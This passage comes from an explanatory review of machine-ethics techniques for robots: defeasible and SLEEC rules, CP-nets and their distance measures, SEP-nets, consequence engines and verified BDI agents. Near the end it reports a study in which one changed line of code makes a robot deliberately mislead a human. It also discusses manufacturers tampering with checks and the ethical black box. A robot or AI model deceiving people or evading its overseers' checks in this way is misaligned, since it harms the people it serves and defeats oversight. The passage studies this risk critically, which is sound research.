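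In another variant, a defeater lifted the ban for the rest of the game once Pac-Man had eaten a ghost. Pac-Man broke the rule 55 times and ate 97 ghosts in 1,000 games. Neufeld and colleagues think the extra points encouraged it to get into positions where eating a ghost was unavoidable. That is plausible, but Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts under the plain vegan rule, and the difference between 43 and 55 violations is small enough to be chance.

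The supervisor checks only the next move, so it can't steer Pac-Man away from a trap several moves ahead unless someone writes a rule about that trap. Later work built the rules into training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) used the supervisor's conclusions to decide when to punish the agent. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) instead defined violations in temporal logic and gave each a penalty. This method handled exceptions, duties with a time element and duties that arise only after a violation, such as apologising for a broken promise. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) made each norm a separate learning objective, which lets designers rank norms and gives formal guarantees about minimising violations.

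### SLEEC rules on a robot

SLEEC rules express defaults and exceptions in structured English. The letters stand for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural, and Townsend and colleagues introduced the format in 2022. Each rule has the form "if this happens, do that, unless…", with as many exceptions as the designer needs. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine such rules for a robot that helps diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre. Their rule for mealtimes is roughly:

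- If the patient isn't ready to eat, remind the patient to eat,
- **unless** the patient is asleep, in which case gently wake the patient within five minutes or else alert the nurse,
- **unless** the patient is in REM sleep, in which case don't wake the patient, but inform the nurse,
- **unless** the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), in which case alert the nurse.

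The order of the exceptions replaces the superiority relation. But in De Sanctis and colleagues' translation into code, an exception applies only if all the conditions above it also hold, so the robot alerts the nurse to the risk of hypoglycaemia only if the patient is in REM sleep. A patient who is awake and at risk just gets a reminder to eat. In defeasible logic, the designer could let the last exception override the default directly.

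The format can express deadlines, and rules can handle consent by recording whether the robot has asked. In one example, a patient wants privacy but the room is too warm, so the robot has to ask permission to leave the door open before starting a training session. This takes one rule for asking, one for a yes and one for a no. As printed, the rule for asking has a mistake. Under its last exception, the robot does nothing if it has not asked for permission, so it never asks. The exception presumably should apply once the robot has asked.

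De Sanctis and colleagues built a separate program that enforces the rules while the robot works. It turns sensor readings into conditions such as "the patient is asleep", works out which obligations apply and sends the robot the corresponding tasks, which override whatever the robot had planned.

They tested the program with 750 sets of randomly chosen conditions, which they fed to it through a small wheeled robot. The program selected the expected obligations every time. The expected answers came from the same rules, so the test shows only that the program follows them. To assess whether the rules were good, they interviewed four researchers who had published on SLEEC rules and revised the set after each interview.

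Enforcement delayed the robot's instructions by an average of 76 milliseconds, of which evaluating the rules took less than 2. To test how evaluation time scales, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 110 artificial rule sets with up to 1,200 clauses, counting each default and each exception as one clause. The time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, which hardly matters for nine rules. The rules are simple chains of conditions, so this growth probably comes from the software that runs them.

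They also demonstrated one rule on ARI, a humanoid robot. By default, the robot should show the patient the next exercise after a one-minute rest, unless the patient does too few repetitions or has physical problems. The robot chose the right response in each situation, but the prototype doesn't yet support delays or deadlines, so it can't enforce the one-minute rest or the five-minute limit in the mealtime rule.

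The enforcement program doesn't work with the robot's planner to choose a course of action either. Each obligation is fixed in advance, and the program reacts once that obligation's conditions hold. By then it may be too late, whereas a planner that took the rules into account might have avoided the situation. De Sanctis and colleagues leave connecting obligations to planning for future work.

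## Preference networks for moral priorities: CP-nets

Defeasible rules settle which duties a robot has. A designer may also want to state which of two outcomes is better, which can depend on the circumstances. At night, for example, silence is better than beeping, unless the floor is wet and someone might slip. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, ranks outcomes using statements of this kind. In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004) aimed to let people describe their preferences without giving numbers, for uses such as product recommendations. Researchers in machine ethics later used the same networks for moral priorities.

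### Preferences with everything else equal

A CP-net has variables, each with a few possible values. For each variable, the designer names its parents, the variables that affect which of its values is better. A table then ranks the variable's values for every combination of the parents' values. Here is a small net for a robot that cleans a care home at night.

| Variable | Parent | Preference |
|---|---|---|
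| Floor | None | Dry is better than wet |
| Sound | Floor | On a dry floor, quiet is better than beeping; on a wet floor, beeping is better than quiet |
| Bedroom doors | Sound | If the robot is quiet, open is better than closed; if it beeps, closed is better than open |

Each preference holds "other things being equal", so it compares only outcomes that differ in the variable it is about and in no other. For example, "dry is better than wet" ranks a dry floor above a wet one only when the sound and the doors are the same in both outcomes.

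A worsening flip changes one variable to a value that its table ranks lower. One outcome is better than another if a chain of worsening flips leads from it to the other. Considering only the floor and the sound, a single chain starting from a dry floor and a quiet robot orders all four combinations. Beeping makes the outcome worse, wetting the floor makes it worse again, and silencing the robot on the wet floor makes it worse still.

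With the doors included, there are eight outcomes.

| Rank | Floor | Sound | Doors | Preferences broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Quiet | Open | None |
| 2 | Dry | Quiet | Closed | Doors |
| 3 | Dry | Beeping | Closed | Sound |
| 4 | Dry | Beeping | Open | Sound, doors |
| 4 | Wet | Beeping | Closed | Floor |
| 6 | Wet | Beeping | Open | Floor, doors |
| 7 | Wet | Quiet | Open | Floor, sound |
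| 8 | Wet | Quiet | Closed | All three |

The two outcomes in fourth place are incomparable, because no chain of worsening flips leads from either one to the other. Breaking the preference about the floor is worse than breaking the one about sound, although the designer never stated this. But the net doesn't determine whether breaking the floor preference is worse than breaking the preferences about sound and doors together. Grandi and colleagues' strict ranking, with the floor in the top tier, would place the outcome with the dry floor above the other.

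The floor takes priority over sound only because the preference about sound reverses when the floor is wet. If the designer instead makes quiet better on any floor, floor and sound become independent, and no chain connects "dry and beeping" with "wet and quiet". The net then can't rank these two outcomes, even if the designer thinks preventing falls matters far more than reducing noise.

### The best outcome is easy to find, but two outcomes are hard to compare

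In an acyclic net, following the arrows from parents to children never leads back to the same variable. A program can find the best outcome of such a net by going through the variables, parents first, and giving each its best value. In the cleaning robot's best outcome, the floor is dry, the robot is quiet and the doors are open. If the floor is already wet, the program keeps that value, and the best outcome is then that the robot beeps and the doors are closed. The running time grows linearly with the number of variables.

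To compare two outcomes, the program has to look for a chain of flips between them. Boutilier and colleagues point out that this is a planning problem in which the worse outcome is the starting state, the better one is the goal, and each line of a table is an action, such as "if the floor is wet, change quiet to beeping". A variable may have to flip back and forth to allow flips in its children, so the chain can be much longer than the list of variables. For yes-or-no variables, the difficulty of the comparison depends on the shape of the graph.

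| Shape of the graph | Comparing two outcomes |
|---|---|
| A tree, in which each variable has at most one parent | Quadratic time |
| Several parents allowed, but no loops even if the direction of the arrows is ignored | Polynomial time |
| At most one directed path between any two variables | NP-complete |
| Any graph, including cyclic ones | PSPACE-complete |

The last result comes from Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2008), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*. They translated planning problems into CP-nets so that a plan exists exactly when one outcome is better than another.

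Checking whether a cyclic net is consistent is just as hard. Some cycles are harmless. For example, a diner may prefer red wine with meat and meat with red wine, but white wine with fish and fish with white wine, which gives two best dinners. Other cycles make the ranking circular. Suppose it is better for a robot to be in the same room as the cat, but better for the cat to be in a different room from the robot. If both are in the kitchen, moving the cat to the bedroom is an improvement, and so is moving the robot after it. Moving the cat back to the kitchen and then the robot are also improvements, so every arrangement would be better than itself.

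Acyclic CP-nets are always consistent, but a robot can seldom set every variable freely. Its planner can reach only some combinations of values, and the net's best outcome may not be among them. Goldsmith and colleagues show that checking whether another reachable outcome is preferred to a given one is PSPACE-complete in general, even when only two outcomes are reachable.

Boutilier and colleagues offer a partial way round this for acyclic nets. A program can sort a list of outcomes so that each comes before any it beats, in time proportional to the number of variables times the square of the length of the list. With thirty variables and ten candidate plans, this takes on the order of 3,000 steps, and nothing else on the list beats the outcome at the top. However, the program also puts incomparable outcomes in some order, so a robot that chose the top outcome couldn't tell from the list whether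 the designer's priorities had determined the choice.

### Two nets and two thresholds

In *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017) argued that CP-nets could represent ethical principles because principles, like preferences, rank possible decisions. They liked that CP-nets use conditional statements, since what people regard as ethical often depends on context, and that they don't require numbers, since some moral theories rank actions without measuring them. They also noted that CP-nets can't express every ordering, and that comparing two options may take too long for an agent that must act quickly in a dilemma.

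Amartya Sen held that morality requires people to judge their own preferences. On this view, a moral code is a ranking of preference rankings. Loreggia and colleagues took up this idea and suggested building such a ranking by measuring how far each person's CP-net is from a reference "moral CP-net".

Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, describe the procedure that grew out of this:

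1. Represent the user's preferences in one CP-net and the ethical priorities in another.
2. Measure the distance between the two nets. If it is below a set threshold, follow the user's preferences.
3. If it isn't, go through the user's preference ordering until a decision turns up that is an acceptable compromise. A separate threshold, on the distance between decisions, defines what is acceptable.

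A hiring committee could use CP-nets to check its preferences among candidates against diversity guidelines. *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018) reports experiments in which decisions that conformed to the ethical priorities were not significantly worse by the user's own preferences. That is encouraging for users, but the experiments measured only what users give up, so a compromise that suits the user well could still be morally poor.

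### Measuring the distance

Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, define the distance by going through every pair of outcomes and adding:

- 0 if both nets rank the pair the same way, or neither ranks it,
- 1 if they rank it in opposite ways,
- a penalty p, at least 0.5 and less than 1, if only one of them ranks it.

They then divide the total by the number of pairs that at least one net ranks, which gives a distance between 0 and 1.

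Suppose the ethical net contains the cleaning robot's preferences about floor and sound. Alice, who manages the care home, agrees that a dry floor is better than a wet one, but she wants the robot to be quiet on any floor. The four outcomes form six pairs. The two nets rank one pair in opposite orders, with "wet and beeping" above "wet and quiet" in the ethical net and below it in Alice's. Only the ethical net ranks "dry and beeping" against "wet and quiet". The reversed pair counts as 1 and the pair ranked by only one net counts as p, so with p = 0.5 the distance is (1 + 0.5)/6 = 0.25.

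The number of pairs grows too fast for this to work with large nets. Nine yes-or-no variables already give 512 outcomes and 130,816 pairs. Loreggia and colleagues show that no polynomial-time program can even decide whether the distance is zero, unless P = NP. They therefore propose two approximations that a program can calculate directly from the tables.

One of these, O-CPD, needs a single order of the variables in which parents come before children in both nets. The program first copies rows in the tables until each variable has the same parents in both nets. Every row on which the nets then disagree adds

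2^(f + m − 1 − k)

to the total, where m is the number of variables, f is how many come after this one in the order, and k is how many parents it has. Dividing by 2^(m − 1) × (2^m − 1), the number of pairs of outcomes, gives the distance. Alice's net differs from the ethical one in a single row, the one for sound on a wet floor. This adds 2^(0 + 2 − 1 − 1) = 1, so her distance is 1/6, or about 0.17. The other approximation, I-CPD, doesn't need a shared order. It replaces f with the number of children the variable has, and divides by the largest total possible.

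Loreggia and colleagues tested both approximations, O-CPD and I-CPD, on randomly generated nets with two to nine variables, 1,000 for each size. At nine variables, the exact distance took about 33 seconds to compute and the approximations about 27 milliseconds. O-CPD was wrong about which of two nets was closer to a third in about 9% of comparisons, and I-CPD in about 13%. Both did better than standard measures of the distance between lists of numbers. The approximations are therefore fairly faithful to the exact distance, at least for random nets, but these tests do not establish whether the exact distance corresponds to anything moral.

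### A small distance can hide a grave disagreement

A second manager, Bob, likes to know where the robot is and wants it to beep on any floor. His net differs from the ethical one only on dry floors. The exact distance between the two nets is again 0.25, and the O-CPD is again 1/6.

If the threshold is 0.3, the robot follows either manager's preferences. It makes needless noise if it follows Bob's, but if it follows Alice's, it stays silent on a wet floor and somebody may fall. The distance can't separate the two cases because it counts reversed pairs, and neither net includes how much is at stake in a pair.

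In O-CPD, the weight of a disagreement depends on the variable's position in the order, even though independent variables can go in any order. With ten independent variables, reversing the preference about the first gives a distance of 512/1,023, while reversing the preference about the last gives 1/1,023. A designer could put the gravest matter first. A disagreement about the first variable always produces a distance of more than one half, so if the floor's wetness came first, a threshold of one half would catch anyone who preferred a wet floor. But only one variable can come first, and the weight roughly halves with each later position.

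Moving the grave matters up doesn't help in Alice's case anyway, because her disagreement is about how to respond to a danger, and a response has to come after the danger it depends on. The distance between nets that disagree in this way can be very small. If the last of ten variables has three parents and the nets disagree about it in only one of the eight possible situations, the distance is about 0.0001, even if that is the situation in which somebody is lying injured on the floor.

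The distance between whole nets may still be useful for noticing that a user's preferences differ widely from the ethical priorities, but it is too coarse a test for letting the robot act. Rossi and Mattei's other threshold applies to particular decisions, but the robot uses it only if the nets have already failed the overall comparison. Checking every decision against the ethical net would catch Alice's silent robot. For grave harms, a designer could also use hard constraints, which Loreggia, Rossi and Venable discuss as a way of representing prohibitions. They also mention "fuzzy" constraints, under which an option is only as good as its worst violation, so many points of agreement can't offset a serious breach.

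### When people accept cutting in line

Rossi and Mattei also ask who should decide what goes into the ethical net. One option is to base it on what people think. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied the everyday rule against cutting in line, which has exceptions that most people recognise but would struggle to list. Someone eating at a deli can usually go to the front for a glass of tap water but not to buy another soda, even if both would hold up the line equally.

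Awad and colleagues recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. They wrote 25 scenarios, 12 set at a deli, 7 at a bathroom and 6 at airport security, and assigned each participant to one of the three places. In one scenario, a diabetic customer urgently needs sugar, and in another, someone at the back of the line has left a jacket in the bathroom.

Participants judged whether cutting in line was acceptable, yes or no. On a scale from −50 (a lot worse off) to +50 (a lot better off), they also rated how it would affect the person cutting, the first, middle and last people in line, and everyone in line combined. They then answered two more questions, about how likely the situation was and what would happen if everyone in that situation cut in line.

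In many scenarios, people were divided over whether cutting in line was acceptable. Their verdicts didn't fit the simple rule that someone may cut if they don't want the main service, such as buying food at the deli. Of all the ratings, the one about everyone doing the same was most strongly linked to the verdicts. The benefit to the person cutting had no detectable effect on the verdicts. People also judged cutting at the airport differently from cutting at the deli or the bathroom, but each place had its own list of reasons for cutting, so the difference may reflect the reasons more than the place.

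A plain CP-net doesn't fit these judgements well, because all its variables are things that someone has preferences about. Being at an airport is a circumstance, and "the last person in line would be 20 points worse off" is an estimate. A designer can handle circumstances by leaving their tables empty, but the net still has no place for estimates. Awad and colleagues therefore defined SEP-nets, which have three kinds of variable:

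- **Scenario variables** describe the situation, such as the place and the reason for cutting in.
- **Evaluation variables** hold estimates, such as the effect on the last person in line. A function works each one out from the scenario and, if necessary, from other estimates.
- **Preference variables** have tables, as in a CP-net, and can depend on variables of any kind.

A SEP-net ranks outcomes only within the same scenario. A direct link from a scenario variable to a preference variable represents a quick judgement based on a rule, such as "never let anyone cut in at the airport". An indirect link, through the estimates, represents slower thinking about consequences or about what everyone could agree to.

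A journal version followed in 2024, and Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) summarise its results under the same title. The task was to predict whether a person would accept a given case of cutting in line. SEP-Table takes its estimates from the distribution of ratings in the training data, and SEP-SVM predicts them with support vector machines, a standard learning method. Both then give the most frequent answer in the training data.

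| Model | Accuracy | Training time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-Table | 78.7% | 22 |
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 78.7% | 109 |
| SEP-SVM | 78.3% | 259 |
| Random forest | 76.5% | 303 |
| VORACE (an ensemble of neural networks) | 71.7% | 181,955 |
| Single support vector machine | 71.2% | 6,157 |

Awad and colleagues' SEP-net model is as accurate as XGBoost, though they write that it outperforms standard machine learning. Its clear advantage is speed, but this hardly matters when both train in about a tenth of a second or less. A better argument for SEP-nets is that someone can inspect the estimates behind a prediction.

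The test also uses few of the features that distinguish CP-nets. It has a single yes-or-no preference variable, so each scenario has only two answers to rank and no chains of flips. The results therefore don't show whether SEP-nets can handle several moral priorities that affect one another. Awad and colleagues stress that the study concerns what people consider right, which may differ from what is right.

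### Duties that arise when another duty is broken

Contrary-to-duty obligations are duties that apply only after someone violates another duty. In *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues (2020) illustrate them with Cattown, a town whose mayor has banned dogs. Fences are also forbidden, but anyone who keeps a dog anyway must have a fence, and any fence must be white.

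Standard deontic logic, the usual logic of duties, can't represent the rule about dog owners. It counts something as obligatory if it is true in every ideal world. Ideal worlds contain no dogs and therefore no fences, so nobody can have a duty to put one up. A CP-net can represent degrees of falling short. From best to worst, its ranking is:

1. no dog and no fence
2. no dog but a fence
3. a dog and a fence
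4. a dog and no fence

The cleaning robot's net has the same structure. The wet floor is the lapse, and beeping is the duty that follows from it.

Calegari and colleagues also use CP-nets to distinguish two kinds of permission. The mayor explicitly allows people to keep a cat or not, so the net represents the two options as equally good, other things being equal. No rule mentions bobcats, so the bobcat variable has no preference table, and outcomes with and without a bobcat are incomparable.

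Explicit permission causes problems if other duties depend on it. Boutilier and colleagues had warned that indifference about a variable can conflict with preferences that depend on that variable. Suppose Cattown adds a rule that cat owners must have a litter tray. Having a cat and a tray is then better than having a cat and no tray. But the net also treats having a cat and not having one as equally good, with or without a tray, which implies that people without a cat ought to have a tray too. If the mayor responds by banning trays in homes without cats, the rules contradict one another.

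Leaving the table for cats empty removes the problem, but it gives cats the same status as bobcats. Calegari and colleagues call their work a preliminary exploration. A follow-up, *How to model contrary-to-duty with GCP-nets* (Loreggia, Calegari and colleagues, 2022), uses generalised CP-nets. As Goldsmith and colleagues define them, these nets can have incomplete or contradictory tables.

### Stating priorities and ranking plans

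TCP-nets extend CP-nets by letting the designer say which of two independent variables matters more, which a plain net can't express. If the designer adds that the floor matters more than the sound, "dry and beeping" ranks above "wet and quiet" even if quiet is always better than beeping. Goldsmith and colleagues' hardness results carry over to TCP-nets, so comparing two outcomes is still PSPACE-complete in general. The priority is also as strict as in Grandi and colleagues' framework, so TCP-nets have the same problem with slight risks.

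Planning is a bigger gap, because Boutilier and colleagues deliberately limited CP-nets to single decisions with known results and left out sequences of states and uncertainty. A designer can partly work around this with variables that describe a whole plan, such as "the resident woke at some point". The variables could even be formulas in temporal logic, each true or false of a given plan. The preference about one value could then depend on whether the plan satisfies another, which a fixed ranking of values doesn't allow.

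The quick method for finding the best outcome would no longer be enough, though. For the night robot, it would pick the outcome in which the resident gets her dose without waking, which no plan can achieve. The robot would have to search for plans and compare their outcomes, and both tasks are hard. In 2022 Awad and colleagues were working on turning their line-cutting data into preferences that an automated planner could use. A robot with such a planner could judge whether breaking a rule was acceptable and also look for the most acceptable way to break it.

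## Robots that predict the consequences of their actions and rank them

In ethical planning, roboticists have mostly started with a working robot and added a layer to its controller that checks or ranks the robot's possible actions before it takes one. The moral principles in these systems are usually simple, but the robot has to apply them while people move around it.

### The ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin introduced the ethical governor for armed military robots in the late 2000s. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) describes the governor as suppressing, restricting or changing a robot's use of lethal force to keep it within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The robot's controller proposes an action, and the governor checks it against these constraints before the robot carries it out.

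Engineers can add a governor, a layer that blocks prohibited actions, to an existing robot and test it separately. But the governor only checks actions that the controller generates. Suppose a robot is carrying laundry down a corridor while a resident walks towards an open lift shaft. The controller's next action is to keep going, and the governor allows this because it breaks no prohibition. To help the resident, the robot needs a component that generates the option of stopping her.

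### The consequence engine

Winfield, Blum and Liu, in *Towards an ethical robot* (2014), gave a robot a simulator of itself and its surroundings, which they call a consequence engine. It works in a loop:

1. List the robot's possible next actions.
2. Simulate each one, including how nearby people will move.
3. Score the predicted outcomes for the people and the robot.
4. Recommend the action with the best score, then start again.

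In a talk, Winfield (2025) illustrated the scoring with four possible moves and a danger scale from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous), where a collision scores 4. The robot picks "ahead right", the move with the lowest combined danger.

The first version ran on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) then used two NAO humanoids, each about 60 cm tall, in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*. One robot had the ethical layer and the other played a human. They moved around a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with two marked places, one of them dangerous.

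The ethical robot worked out where the "human" was heading from the direction of its gaze. It then considered going to either marked place or to one of three points on the human's predicted path, and dropped any of those points it couldn't reach before the human. Its simulator assumed that both robots walk in straight lines and stop if they come within half a metre of each other, so the ethical robot could protect the human by blocking its path.

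The scores were meant to follow Asimov's three laws, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety third. Vanderelst and Winfield tested these priorities in four experiments of five trials each.

| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Its own goal is the dangerous place | Went to the safe place instead |
| The human orders it to the dangerous place | Obeyed |
| The human walks towards danger | Blocked the human's path, then continued to its own goal |
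| The human walks towards danger after ordering the robot elsewhere | Blocked the human's path, then carried out the order |

The robot behaved as the laws require, but the conditions were very favourable. Overhead cameras tracked both robots, and the ethical robot knew in advance which place was dangerous. The robot standing in for the human moved at 3 centimetres a second, less than half the ethical robot's top speed and about one-fortieth of a pedestrian's walking speed.

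The scoring formula doesn't always follow the order of the laws, either. It rates the human's safety from 0 to 1, depending on the distance from danger. If the rating is above 0.75, the action's score depends only on obedience and the robot's own safety. Otherwise, the rating is the score. An action that leaves the human 33 centimetres from the danger therefore scores about 0.69, while one that keeps the human perfectly safe but disobeys an order can't score more than 0.25. Given that choice, the robot would obey the order and leave the human close to the danger. This didn't show up in the experiments because the human was always heading straight for the dangerous place, where the safety rating is close to zero.

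People are also entitled to take some risks. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) describes a variant in which the robot calls out "danger!" If the human replies that they have understood, the robot reclassifies them from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and lets them walk on.

### Two people in danger at once

Winfield's group also started the ethical robot midway between two "humans" that were both heading for danger, and gave it no rule for choosing between them. In three of five trials with NAO robots, it set off towards one, then changed course towards the other. The e-pucks had switched targets in the same way, and *on internal models part 2 ethical robot* (Winfield, 2014) shows a run in which the robot rescued neither.

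Winfield calls the robot "pathologically indecisive", partly because its engine compares the options again about once a second and may choose a different one each time. To limit needless switching, the NAO code acted on a new best option only if it beat the next best by a clear margin, but this wasn't enough to prevent the indecision.

The moral question here is easy, because saving one human is as good as saving the other and much better than saving neither. The robot could toss a coin, as long as it then stuck to the result. Nothing in an engine that scores one move at a time makes it stick to a choice, but a planner that compares whole plans would account for the risk that changing course halfway saves nobody.

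### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

Another group of researchers wanted to prove things about a robot's choices, which is difficult when a numerical formula produces them. They used belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs, which represent an agent's beliefs about the world, its long-term goals and the goals it is currently pursuing. Rules such as "if you believe this and want that, do this" determine what the agent does, so a person can trace each decision back to a rule and the beliefs that triggered it.

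In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues added an ethical policy to such an agent. Their system, Ethan, is for emergencies in which an uncrewed aircraft's normal procedures no longer apply. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), a separate planner suggests plans and labels each with the principles it would violate, such as avoiding collisions or obeying the rules of the air. The agent then ranks the plans using a policy for that context, which orders the principles by importance and allows ties between them.

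The agent prefers plans whose violations are less serious and fewer. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) retells a scenario in which the aircraft has to make an emergency landing and its policy ranks four principles. One option is a field with overhead power lines. Landing there could damage critical infrastructure and objects on the ground, which violates the top principle.

Suppose there are two other sites, one that violates the second and third principles and one that violates only the second. The agent rejects the field with the power lines because its worst violation is more serious than any at the other sites. The worst violation at both remaining sites is of the second principle, so the agent chooses the site with fewer violations. As in Grandi and colleagues' ranking of values over whole plans, no number of lesser violations can outweigh a more serious one.

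### What model checking proves

A model checker is a program that explores every state another program can reach and tests whether a given statement always holds. For a BDI agent, it feeds in every combination of beliefs the agent might receive from its sensors and planner, then checks what the agent does with each.

Dennis and colleagues used this method to prove that their agent chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". According to *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), the agent never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical if it has an ethical one, and if every plan violates some principle, it picks the least unethical.

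This proof is stronger evidence than a set of trials because it covers situations that nobody thought to stage. But it covers only the agent's choices, so the landing can still go wrong. If the camera mistakes a crowd for a hedge, a verified agent may land on the crowd. If the planner overlooks an empty airstrip, the agent can't choose it. The policy itself may also be bad. An agent whose policy ranked avoiding power lines above avoiding people would pass the same check, because it would still pick the best plan by that ranking.

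Researchers still recommend the method. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that for one BDI language, Gwendolen, the checker examines the same code the robot will run, and does so in advance, so it doesn't slow the robot down. It can check, for example, that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location, but not that the robot is actually there.

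### Joining the two approaches

The consequence engine was hard to verify. In an early attempt, researchers rewrote it in special-purpose languages and placed it in a five-by-five grid, but the resulting probabilities differed greatly from those in the robot experiments. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) therefore kept the simulator but replaced the scoring formula with belief-desire-intention (BDI) rules.

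Their ethical layer first simulates the tasks that the robot's controller suggests. If the human would end up too close to danger under all of them, a planner adds three points where the robot could intercept the human. The robot then compares the options by these measures, in order:

1. how far the human ends up from danger,
2. how close the robot gets to the place it was ordered to go, if there was an order,
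3. how far the robot ends up from danger.

Two options tie on a measure if both are good enough, and the robot then compares them on the next measure. For example, two options tie on human safety if both keep the human more than 1.5 metres from danger. Keeping the measures separate removes the flaw in the earlier formula, because obedience now matters only if the options tie on human safety.

Bremner and colleagues repeated the four NAO experiments, reporting one representative trial of each, and the robot again followed the laws. In a fifth experiment, they added a tie-breaker that favours arriving early and waiting for the human. The robot, which had misjudged the walking times and approached the human from the side without the tie-breaker, now stood in the human's path in time, but much closer to the danger. They also reduced the safety distance from 1.5 metres to 1 metre for this trial,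 so the tie-breaker may not be the only reason for the change.

The model checker confirmed that the robot's choices respect all three laws, but the work grew very quickly with the number of options.

| Options compared | States explored | Time per law |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three, with any combination of inputs | Unknown | Stopped after a week |
| Three, with only consistent comparisons | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

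"Consistent" means, for instance, that if option A is safer than B and B is safer than C, then A is safer than C. This is reasonable for distances, and Bremner and colleagues prove it informally. They also argue that three options are enough to verify the layer, because it generates three extra tasks. But in the rescue experiments the robot compared five options, those three plus two from its controller. The result very likely carries over, since picking the best of five works the same way, but the model checker didn't establish it.

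The checker also examined a model that a program had extracted from the robot's Python code, not the code itself. Bremner and colleagues recommend building a checker that works on Python directly.

### One changed line of code

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) raised an objection to their own work in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*. They had two NAO robots play a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. One robot played the human and walked to one of two buttons without knowing which would bring a reward. The other robot knew the answer and could stand still, go to either button or point to either one.

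For each option, the robot predicted how good the outcome would be for the human and for itself. One line of code determined how it used these predictions.

| What the robot maximises | What it did |
|---|---|
| The human's outcome | Pointed out the right button if the human was heading for the wrong one |
| Its own outcome | Went to the right button itself, whatever the human did |
| The human's outcome with the sign reversed | Pointed to the wrong button if the human was heading for the right one |

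To help people, a robot needs to know what they want and how they will react, and it can use the same knowledge to exploit them. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that ethical robots could make matters worse unless laws govern how people build and use them.

This objection to ethical layers is weaker if robots would have that knowledge anyway, as many will. Winfield's group also used a consequence engine just to get a robot down a corridor without coming too close to five other robots, and it predicted their movements in much the same way. If a delivery robot already predicts where people will walk, an ethical layer that uses those predictions adds little for an attacker to exploit. The objection is more serious for a layer that adds new information, such as what a particular resident fears or whose advice she trusts.

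Verification offers some protection, because a robot with the altered line would fail a check that it puts the human first. But somebody has to run the check on the installed software, and a manufacturer that wants a manipulative robot won't. Vanderelst and Winfield consider a form of access control in which a secure server must confirm the robot's ethical rules, and the robot shuts down if this fails. They think it is feasible but unlikely to stop a determined designer or hacker.

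Bremner and colleagues' robot also has an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It logs where everyone was, which options the robot considered, how each one scored, the robot's beliefs and the rule it applied. An investigator could see from the log that a robot had repeatedly chosen the worst option for the human. This would help establish who was responsible, but only after the harm had occurred, and only if the manufacturer hadn't also tampered with the recorder.

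### When a second person interrupts

Asimov's laws don't help a robot decide which of two people to serve when neither is in danger. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) bases this decision on the users' own priorities. In its example, a robot is urgently guiding Alice, who has a small child with her, to a bathroom when Bob, who is elderly, interrupts to ask the way to the pharmacy. Alice and Bob have already ranked, from 1 to 5, how much priority various groups deserve.

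| Who deserves priority | Alice's ranking | Bob's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| Disabled people | 2 | 3 |
| People in a hurry | 3 | 3 |
| People with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
| People with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 |

The robot negotiates with itself, taking each person's side in turn. It starts with the person who interrupted and reveals one circumstance per round. Bob is elderly, which is worth 2 by Alice's ranking. Her circumstances are worth 4 + 3 = 7, so, acting for Alice, the robot rejects his claim. It then cites Alice's child, which is worth 5 by Bob's ranking, against 4 for his age. Alice should go first by Bob's own ranking, so the robot accepts for him and keeps guiding her. If neither side can accept, the robot uses a default such as first come, first served. Recognised emergencies override this procedure.

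Reichert and colleagues invented ten users and worked out by hand who should win in each of the 45 possible pairs, first with one person interrupting and then with the other. The program gave the expected answer in all 90 cases. Like the SLEEC tests, this shows only that the program works as designed, because the expected answers came from the same profiles the program used. A decision took between 1 and 1.6 seconds, even with 100 rankings per user. All the tests were simulated, with no real users and at most two people competing for the robot.

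Adding up the rankings has a drawback that Grandi and colleagues wanted to avoid. Under Alice's ranking, someone who is in a hurry and dislikes crowds scores 6 and so goes ahead of someone with a health condition, who scores 5.

The default rule also rewards selfishness. If the current user ranks their own circumstances at 5 and everyone else's at 1, the robot, acting on their behalf, will reject most claims. The negotiation then tends to end without agreement, and the current user keeps the robot because they came first. Reichert and colleagues limit false claims by verifying some emergencies, for example by scanning a boarding pass, but they leave fully strategic users to future work.

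### When to depart from an assigned task

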